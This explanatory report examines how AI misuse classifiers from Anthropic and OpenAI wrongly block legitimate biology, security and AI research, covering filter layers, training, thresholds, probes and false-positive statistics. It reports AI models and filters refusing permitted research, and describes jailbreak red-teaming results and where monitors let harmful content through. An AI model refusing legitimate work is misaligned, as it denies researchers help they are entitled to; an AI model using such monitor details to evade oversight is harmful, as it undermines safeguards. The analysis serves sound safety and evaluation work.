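# False positives of AI misuse classifiers on legitimate biology, security and AI safety research

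## What misuse classifiers are and when a block counts as a false positive

A misuse classifier, or filter, is an automated system that runs alongside an AI model and flags inputs and outputs that the developer considers dangerous. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run filters on their strongest models, largely to keep people from getting help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The filters also block scientists, security staff and students who have no such aim. Some of these blocks are mistakes and others are what the developer intended, and much of the disagreement over "false positives" comes from treating the two alike.

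A chemist who wants a better treatment for snakebite could use a computer to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to the toxin and disables it. This approach is newer than making antivenom by injecting a little venom into a horse or another large animal and harvesting the antibodies, which is slow and costly according to Science News' *Lethal snake venom may be countered by new AI-designed proteins*. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington has already published binders against deadly snake toxins in *Nature*, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Neutralizing deadly snake toxins* (2025).

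Suppose the chemist now asks an AI model to plan the same work for another venom by choosing a starting scaffold, designing the surface that touches the toxin, and checking that the binder doesn't attach to other proteins. This is ordinary antivenom research, but the request contains the word "toxin". *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives keywords for dangerous pathogens and toxins as an example of what filters look for.

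The chemist is hypothetical, but such a refusal is plausible. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on sets of protein-design tasks that differed only in their target. It put a target in the highest risk tier if its organism was on the US list of select agents (pathogens and toxins under special federal control) or needed the strictest laboratory containment, or if UniProt, the public protein database, tagged it with the keyword "toxin". Snake toxins carry that tag, which was enough on its own. The four Claude models tested refused every prompt in that tier. This doesn't prove that the word "toxin" triggered the refusals, because at least some of the prompts also stated that the target was a select agent. The same models also often refused the matching task for a harmless human protein, so the kind of work probably mattered too.

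### The layers a request passes through

There are up to four checks between the chemist's question and a finished answer. Developers combine them in the hope that they will fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses.

An input filter reads the message before the model answers. Simple filters match keywords. More elaborate ones are language models that assess the meaning of a text and return a probability that it contains harmful material, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. The filter acts when the score exceeds a threshold set by the developer, regardless of how the model would have answered.

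What the chemist sees next depends on the product. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, showed an error message and let the user continue with the older Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*. Sonnet 4.6 showed a notice headed "Chat paused", which one user copied into the discussion thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. The notice included the admission that the safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats". With Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a less capable model answers the question instead, and the user gets a message about the switch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

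When people reach the model through their own software, a blocked request comes back as a normal response, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and a label for the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A program that checks only for errors will miss the block. A sample response that AWS, Amazon's cloud service, publishes for developers has an empty answer and a one-sentence explanation that mentions "violative cyber content". Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal ends the run in an automated design pipeline, where each step feeds the next.

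If the input filter lets the message through, the model itself may still refuse. Developers train models on examples of declining dangerous requests and reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. A model usually refuses in prose, and the refusal can be full or partial. In the test by Weidener and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview directly refused about 6% of the prompts in the highest risk tier and gave partial, hedged answers to 64%. The Claude models gave no partial answers in that tier. In a follow-up run on two of them, the great majority of refusals arrived from Anthropic's service already marked as filtered, which suggests that the classifier produced most of the refusals.

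A model refusal and a filter block are easy to confuse. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both can reach a developer under the heading "refusal", and the policy-area label identifies the classifier behind a block.

The output filter checks the answer as the model writes it. Checking only the question would miss some misuse, because an innocent-looking question can draw out a hazardous answer, and someone can split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps. When the output filter fires, the text stops partway, so the chemist might get only the scaffold and half of the surface design. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers this case for developers.

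The last check comes after the conversation. Staff and automated tools go through stored logs for patterns that no single message shows, such as repeated probing around one sensitive subject. With Fable 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. (It has since developed a system in which business customers hold the data themselves, as Anthropic describes in *Made with Fable 5.1*.)

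Users can't see log review happening, but they may lose access because of it. Tom's Guide, citing *The New York Times*, reports that in 2026 Anthropic cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, without knowing whether they meant any harm (*Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). An error in log review can therefore harm a researcher much more than the loss of one answer would.

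### Dual-use work

All of these checks run into the same difficulty with the chemist's request, which is that the knowledge in it is dual-use and can heal or harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives examples from ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A description of this work that left out its purpose would mention only growing a pathogen and purifying a poison.

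A newer example comes from gene therapy, where adeno-associated viruses carry therapeutic genes into a patient's cells. Designers need to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic found that its strongest models could do this better than specialised protein software, though nobody had trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

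A filter can assess the steps in a request, but it has only the user's account of their purpose. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like routine research. A filter that covers all of toxicology will also flag work on a binder that neutralises snake venom, even though this is at the mild end of the dual-use range.

### Why the filters came in 2025, and what they cover now

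Anthropic's filters first targeted a much narrower area than toxicology. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company commits to stronger protections for more capable models. At the policy's second level, the protections against misuse included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Refusal training is known to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

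In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the next level up, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and added classifiers that monitor inputs and outputs in real time. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy allowed it to apply them as a precaution, and it preferred to test and refine them before they became necessary.

Anthropic wanted the filters to prevent extended, start-to-finish help with such weapons, especially through "universal" jailbreaks that work repeatedly across a long chain of questions. It did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, and gave the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example. It conceded at the outset that the filters might block legitimate questions.

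A year later, when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic listed a far wider scope for its classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs). It said it had gone beyond weapons questions in biology because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research, and because the models had become better at real laboratory science. For the time being, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the fallback model.

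Anthropic later narrowed its biology and cyber filters. It reported that as of Fable 5.1, in September 2026, life sciences research and development still went to the weaker Opus models, as did security tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find vulnerabilities). AI research can also trigger a filter. Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists block categories for building competing models and for asking a model to reproduce its internal reasoning.

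### Three kinds of block

People on the receiving end tend to call any block on honest work a false positive. That runs together three things with different causes.

A misfire is a block on plainly harmless content. For example, git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of a program, could trigger the Sonnet 4.5 filters because they resemble text encoded to disguise it. Anthropic did not intend to block these hashes, and said the filters were not meant for general scientific discussion or educational content either.

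A safety-margin block catches content that is very probably harmless but close to something the developer wants to stop. Anthropic illustrates this with a line across a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful. It places the line some way inside the benign part so that dangerous requests that look a little milder than they are will still be blocked. When Fable 5 launched, the margin was very wide, and people who wanted help with lab results, symptoms or biology homework could be switched to the fallback model.

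A block is intended when it stops dual-use work that the developer has decided to restrict, regardless of who asks. After narrowing its biology filter in August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would still hand over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The antivenom request belongs to two of those fields, so a block on Fable 5 would be the filter working as designed, however little danger the chemist poses.

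In this terminology, misfires and safety-margin blocks are false positives because the filter's own rules permit the content, while intended blocks are not false positives. Whether a block is a false positive therefore depends on both the request and the rules in force. A block on the antivenom request would have been a false positive under the ASL-3 rules of 2025, which targeted weapons work from start to finish, but it is an intended block under Fable 5's rules.

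Researchers who score filters also have to decide which refusals count as false positives. Weidener and colleagues counted a refusal as a false positive only when the target was a harmless human protein, and counted refusals in the highest risk tier as correct detections. Their scoring would have counted a refusal of the antivenom chemist's request as a correct detection.

The remedy for a false positive is a better classifier. Narrowing the safety margin of an existing classifier lets more dangerous content through. A classifier that distinguishes harmless from dangerous text more accurately can use a narrower margin without missing more dangerous content, and it will also wrongly flag fewer commit hashes. Anthropic took this approach in its August update. It rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, described benign uses in detail and retrained the classifier.

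That kind of progress does little for the antivenom chemist. Suppose a thousand people send the same request about a toxin, word for word, and one of them wants to hurt somebody. The filter must treat identical texts the same way, so it either blocks 999 honest researchers or helps the one person who intends harm. More training can't fix this, because nothing in the text distinguishes that person from the others. Adding a job title doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone can type one. In one version of their test, Weidener and colleagues used standing instructions to tell the model that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher on approved work. The two Claude models they tried still refused every prompt in the highest risk tier. If such a statement did get requests past the filter, it would also work for the person who intends harm.

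Blocks of this kind probably affect real projects. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a researcher describes asking AI models how the genetic diversity of Lassa virus in Nigeria could guide the choice of sequences for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude gave limited help. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave much more, and the researcher then used it to design vaccine components. This is one person's account, and because ChatGPT and Claude gave some help, their limits may have come from the models' own caution rather than a filter. Still, the request is a clear example of legitimate virology that a broad filter is designed to catch.

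A developer can narrow what it intends to block by changing its rules, as Anthropic did when it began to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Deciding whether to allow a request that is still restricted requires information about the user, which someone has to check. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic releases one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is for vetted people and organisations. Its successor, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to verified organisations.

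## How the filters decide and what their makers report about wrongful blocks

A researcher without verified access has to use the ordinary filter, whatever it blocks. Anthropic has published how it builds such a filter and how often early versions interfered with ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter, both language models, which learn what to block from a written list of rules that Anthropic calls a constitution.

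### From written rules to training examples

The rules are written in plain English. The example Sharma and colleagues published covers only chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, making, formulating or delivering the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. It also forbids help with evading export controls and suppliers' checks. A much longer list describes what the filter should allow, such as the uses of common medicines, school laboratory procedures and the chemistry of fireworks.

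The permitted list also contains phishing scams, counterfeit money and fake IDs, because Sharma and colleagues wanted this filter to ignore crimes unrelated to chemical weapons. The model itself can still refuse to help with them. These rules allow the antivenom chemist's request because snake toxins aren't on Schedule 1, so blocking it would be a false positive.

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and Sharma and colleagues had an AI model write them. They used a version that had not been trained to refuse, because it had to produce forbidden questions and answers as well as harmless ones. It wrote requests for the categories on both lists and then answered them. Another model removed the cases in which the first model had refused anyway. The team then created more examples by translating the existing ones, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that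 the classifier would recognise the same content in different wording. They also added harmless text from outside contractors.

Including the harmless examples based on the permitted list in training also improved the filter's performance against jailbreaks by more than 40%. This happened because the team only allowed the filter to block a fixed share of harmless requests. A classifier that has never seen school chemistry may block it, and the team would then have to make the filter more lenient overall to stay within the limit, which lets more attacks through. In early experiments, the team could also reduce false positives by finding topics that one version blocked too often and adding them to the permitted list for the next.

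The team built the classifiers from a raw language model because a finished chatbot whose safety training taught it to treat all talk of explosives as harmful would struggle with a rule that covers only chemical weapons. The team also dropped the output of an automated attack generator from the training data, because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the boundary unclear. That made the data cleaner, but toxicologists routinely send harmless requests that are close to that boundary. The permitted list mostly covers household, school and industrial chemistry.

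### Scoring a message and an answer

The system scores a message by putting the conversation inside a fixed set of instructions and having the classifier complete a sentence about whether it was harmful. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the "harmful" ending.

Under these instructions, the classifier must flag text that it can't make sense of at all and any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. This is a precaution, because attackers hide requests in these ways. If later filters have a similar rule, that would explain the blocks on git commit hashes.

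The answer needs a different method, because users expect to see it word by word. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely it is that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The running score is the highest estimate so far:

score after *t* tokens = max[σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ)]

Here z is the classifier's raw output at each token, and σ is the logistic function, which turns z into a probability. The answer stops when the score passes the threshold.

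The score can only rise, so one high estimate is enough to end an answer, even if everything after it would have been harmless. Longer answers therefore give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. The filter can also stop an answer too late. In a test with about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the user would have seen harmful detail before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

### Where to put the threshold

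Imagine a filter that gives five requests the following scores:

| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0.02 |
| A school question about titration | 0.35 |
| A disguised request for weapons help | 0.55 |
| A graduate exam question about how nerve agents affect the body | 0.60 |
| An open request for weapons help | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the filter blocks no harmless requests but catches only one of the two harmful ones, so its recall is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 100% but also blocks the student with the exam question. No threshold gets all five requests right, because the exam question scores higher than the disguised request. That would require a classifier that scores the disguised request higher.

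The numbers are invented, but developers face the same choice. Sharma and colleagues first decided how many false positives they would accept. They then tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Two limits used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer conversations, and the rate on single questions could be at most 5%. The third limit allowed up to 5 extra points on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless prompts. A filter's false-positive rate is therefore partly its developer's choice. None of these limits applied specifically to scientific questions, so a filter could have met all three while wrongly blocking scientists much more often than other users.

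Retraining a filter to catch more attacks can increase false positives, just as lowering its threshold can. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company trained a classifier on generated variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably become more likely to block biology in general, and that training it on more examples of harmless advanced biology would help.

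### What the first versions blocked

The earliest figures are out of date, but they show how far a developer can move along this trade-off. Anthropic's prototype filter guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues had set it up to put resistance to attack ahead of almost everything else. In a bug-bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

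The team then expanded the permitted list, retuned the thresholds and trained on more varied data. With the new method and the same broad rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Anthropic publicised a smaller figure, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, for a filter that covers only chemical weapons. A rate and an increase aren't perfectly comparable, but the gap suggests that the breadth of the rules matters a good deal, even when the technique stays the same.

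Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports a test of this narrower filter against 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts got harmful answers from the unguarded model 86% of the time and from the guarded one 4.4% of the time. However, one team found a universal jailbreak near the end of a week-long public challenge.

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues ran the filter on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points above the model's own, or about 19 more conversations. The increase was too small to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. Because the sample was not limited to harmless conversations, some of those 19 blocks may have been correct.

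Of 1,000 chemistry queries the team selected from WildChat, the model refused 3.6% and the filter blocked another 3.4%. The filter's 3.4% is about nine times the increase it caused on general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA.

The filter blocked about one in four graduate-level chemistry questions in a test where it added almost nothing to refusals overall. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry. They have some evidence for this, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. The permitted list may also have contributed, because little of it concerns research.

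Sharma and colleagues also estimated that the computing power used by the filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on Anthropic's list prices and the average length of real conversations, about 19,000 tokens of input and 600 of output.

For biology, Anthropic published a different kind of figure when it introduced its ASL-3 filters with Claude Opus 4. It ran the release candidates on WMDP, a set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. The filters blocked 64.6% of the WMDP questions and 72.3% of the virology questions.

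Anthropic lists these results as coverage, or evidence that the filters catch a broad range of harmful biology. It didn't expect 100%, because both sets leave out the most dangerous material. But the same results mean that a virologist with a practical question of this sort would probably have got no answer. Anthropic may well have intended these blocks, in which case a false positive figure would leave them out.

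### Anthropic's successor: a cheap check on everything, then a closer look

Checking the question and the answer separately can miss misuse, because each may look innocent without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the question. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found serious holes about half as often per attempt as they did with the older pair, but the new classifier used 50% more compute.

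To reduce compute, the team put a lightweight check in front of the stronger classifier. The first check covers all traffic, and it sends the conversations it flags to the stronger classifier rather than blocking them. It can therefore be wrong quite often without disrupting users.

In the final version, the cheap check doesn't read text at all. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes each token. A "probe" multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability of harm:

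probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe for a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

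Two changes in training help the probe avoid false alarms. In one, the team averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that the probe would react only to sustained evidence, not to a single token that gets a high score for no good reason.

The other problem arises when training labels apply to whole answers. If two answers share the same harmless opening but only one turns dangerous later, that opening is labeled "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, and the classifier learns to give it a score of about 50%. The new method gives very little weight to passages that the probe already scores as harmless, so its score can stay low until the danger appears, but it heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless answer.

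When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues tested this on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, using a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a closer look, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries, which it would have blocked in normal use.

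Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of this work, gives the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and calls it an 87% drop from the original system. In the paper, however, the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any it was right to flag. The 87% drop is also not a like-for-like comparison, because the older figure of 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured on a different sample for a filter with different rules.

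The paper contains a better comparison, because the team also rebuilt the older design and measured it on production traffic:

| System | Production queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the rebuilt older system | Serious holes found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
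| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third between the first system and the last, but the last refused more than either system in between. Even this comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the systems guarded different Claude models with different users. The team had also tuned the earlier filters to flag about 0.1% of WildChat, so low rates on general traffic are unsurprising. The clearest gains were in cost and resistance to attack. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

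The most relevant result for scientists is that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues report this in one sentence and give no number. A wrong flag from the probe normally leads only to a second check, but the probe also supplies more than half of the final score, so some of its tendency to flag harmless science could carry over into the final decision. The rate of 0.05% across all traffic can't show whether this happens, because most people who use Claude aren't asking about advanced chemistry.

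The figure is also a poor guide to Anthropic's later models. It comes from a filter that targeted weapons work, and the filter on Fable 5 covers far more of biology and chemistry.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI also follows a check that takes little compute with one that takes more, but it sorts traffic by subject. It used a reasoning model to screen prompts to its o3 and o4-mini models, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI later described a fuller design in the July 2025 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web.

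A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model assigns the content to a risk category and decides whether the user may see it. These checks cover the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

The most serious category is work on weapons with hardly any legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" covers any substantial help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this category includes work on vaccines and treatments. General explanations count as low risk.

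Under that wording, the researcher who wanted help with a Lassa vaccine could easily run into an intended block, since Lassa is a virus. The antivenom chemist might not be blocked, because a snake toxin can't replicate. Anthropic's later rules for Fable 5 restrict both kinds of work, so a block that would be a false positive at one company can be intended at another.

OpenAI reported precision and recall for both stages. It set the subject classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology conversations, then tested the classifier on a sample meant to resemble real traffic. The classifier caught 96.0% of the biology conversations (recall), and 73.7% of the conversations it flagged were about biology (precision). The only consequence for the rest was an unnecessary second check.

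Mistakes by the reasoning model matter more, because it decides what to block. OpenAI tested it on a deliberately difficult set of examples, all labelled by biology experts, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and borderline cases between high and low risk. The model caught 83.8% of the content it should have blocked. Its precision was 64.7%, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged were allowed under OpenAI's own rules.

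The 35% is a share of the flagged items, so it doesn't show what share of legitimate biology OpenAI blocked. Calculating that would require knowing how many harmless items the test contained. OpenAI said it had favoured recall over precision, and warned that the system would sometimes block safe uses. Biosecurity experts who attacked the agent before its release also reported 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious in a safe conversation about biology.

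The choice of first check affects biologists in particular. Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first check looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. OpenAI's design therefore sends almost everything a biologist writes to the reasoning model, so the outcome depends heavily on how that model classifies it. Anthropic's design sends a biologist's text for closer review only when the probe flags it, but the probe seems prone to flagging scientific text.

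A year later, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra, the two stronger models in the GPT-5.6 family, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). If a classifier fires, the answer pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it, according to a summary of the card by the security company NeuralTrust. OpenAI also let users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. It kept the same safeguards in the versions of Sol and Luna (the smallest model in the family) that it released in August 2026.

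The card reports how often OpenAI's models answered harmless prompts about advanced biology without refusing unnecessarily. GPT-5.4 did so 69.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.9%. OpenAI tested the models' own responses, with no filter involved, so these figures don't measure the filters' false-positive rate. A biologist using Sol could therefore get very few refusals from the model and still be blocked by the filters.

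The improvement came with a drop in safe responses. On dual-use prompts, their share fell from 95.5% with GPT-5.4 to 91.1% with Sol, and on the most severe prompts it fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. Making the model more willing to answer involves the same trade-off as raising a filter's threshold for blocking. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes how Sol behaved without the outer safeguards. The model occasionally included potentially hazardous material, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. As models become more willing to answer, the filter has to stop more of this material.

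OpenAI reports one result for its safeguards against new kinds of biological threat. Red-teamers attempted six tasks that stand in for such threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. That recall figure doesn't measure how much harmless work the safeguards block, since a filter that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

### What the developers report

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published results from a benchmark by the biology software company LatchBio. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the tasks written to test for misuse and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. The overall score is a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low unless both parts are high, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. According to xAI, no other model in the test got above 50% on both measures. More than a third of the routine tasks still went uncompleted. This is a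 benchmark score for a model at work, and it can't show how often a filter blocks xAI's customers.

The refusal rates given earlier for Google's Gemini come from the outside test by Weidener and colleagues, who measured the service's responses rather than the performance of any one filter. Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which warns in its survey of safeguards that automated monitoring may block many legitimate scientific queries. The survey doesn't estimate how many.

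The table covers wrongful blocks and the measures closest to them. The published figures have different denominators, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. Except for the GPT-5.6 Sol figure, the Anthropic and OpenAI figures describe systems from 2025 or earlier, and both companies have changed their filters since.

| Who reports it, and for what | Figure | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
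| Sharma and colleagues: Anthropic's prototype | About 44% refused | Claude.ai traffic |
| Sharma and colleagues: improved method, same broad rules | About 1.74% false positives | Claude.ai traffic |
| Sharma and colleagues: chemical-weapons filter | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
| The same filter | 3.4% blocked, beyond the model's own refusals | 1,000 WildChat queries about chemistry |
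| The same filter | 1.50% and 26.05% false positives | Chemistry questions from MMLU and GPQA |
| Anthropic: classifier retrained on new jailbreaks, 2025 | 21.5% false positives, up from 17.9% | Biology questions from GPQA |
| Cunningham and colleagues: probe and larger classifier | 0.05% flagged, rightly or wrongly | All queries in a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| OpenAI: reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent, 2025 | About 35% of flags wrong | Flagged items in a deliberately hard biology test |
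| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters, 2026 | 1.1% refused unnecessarily | Harmless prompts about advanced biology |
| xAI: Grok 4.6 | 35.2% not completed, for whatever reason | Routine tasks in LatchBio's benchmark |
| Frontier Model Forum: filters in general | No figure | None |

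## How to read a published false-positive rate

Scientists usually want to know how often a filter will block their own work, but none of the published figures measures that directly. The numerator of a false-positive rate depends on which blocks the developer counts as mistakes. The denominator may be all traffic, user sessions, biology requests or a set of harmless test questions, and changing it can change the rate a hundredfold even when the filter stays the same.

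### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of all traffic on a service where biology research makes up 1% of traffic. These numbers are illustrative, although the filter built by Cunningham and colleagues did flag 0.05% of queries, counting both correct and mistaken flags. Out of a million requests, 10,000 come from biology research, and the filter wrongly blocks 500 overall. Biologists lose 5 of their 10,000 requests (0.05%) if the wrongful blocks fall evenly on all users, but 500 (5%) if they all fall on biology research.

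The general rule is:

biologists' rate = overall rate × (biology's share of wrongful blocks ÷ biology's share of traffic)

A filter against biological weapons probably makes most of its mistakes on people who write about biology, so its overall false-positive rate can understate the rate for biologists. The smaller their share of traffic, the larger the gap can be. If biology research made up only 0.1% of traffic, an overall rate of 0.05% could mean that the filter blocks half of biologists' requests.

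A rate per session is harder to interpret, because a session with one blocked request out of fifty counts the same as a session in which the filter blocked everything. One block can also affect later requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a conversation in its apps that falls back to a weaker Opus model stays on that model until the user switches back, and the original request can then trigger the filter again if it is still in the conversation. The user may lose the stronger model for an afternoon, but the rate still counts this as one affected session.

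The numerator needs the same care. In a document on Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", so its figures exclude intended blocks.

A relative reduction in false positives doesn't give the rate before or after the change. Anthropic reported that the newest cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives than before, which could mean a fall from 10% to 4% or from 0.1% to 0.04%. Anthropic also attributes part of the drop to letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) had listed finding vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that the filter was supposed to block. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from a change in the rules, and the 60% figure may overstate how much better the filter has become at following them.

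A raw count is more useful than a percentage alone because it shows the numerator and denominator. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, reports that the model needed help from a fallback model on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The count includes justified blocks.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a filter screens a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It correctly flags 95 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of roughly 5,100 flags are correct, so the precision is about 2%.

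In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful):

precision = (*b* × recall) ÷ [*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate]

The filter in the example would look very different on a test set with more harmful requests in it:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Precision of the same filter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% |
| 8% | 94.3% |
| 2% | 79.5% |
| 0.01% (the example above) | 1.9% |

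Test sets tend to resemble the top of this table. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of systems that look for AI agents behaving abnormally, for example because an attacker has taken them over. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

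Abbasi and colleagues also built their own detectors and calculated how they would perform if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions. One detector did quite well on a common measure, ranking a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one about 88% of the time. But at the 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions in the test resembled attacks. Biologists' legitimate requests resemble misuse in the same way, so a misuse filter will probably do worse in a biology department than in the general population.

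The true base rate for biological misuse is very uncertain, so researchers have to assume one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict an AI model's misconduct before it happens, assumed 8%, based on the rate of malicious user queries. Even at that fairly high rate, no model in the test both caught at least 75% of the bad cases and was right in at least 70% of its alarms.

OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent had 64.7% precision on a deliberately hard test set. In ordinary use, harmful requests are probably much rarer, which would lower the precision, but harmless requests are also easier to classify, which would raise it. The published figure isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

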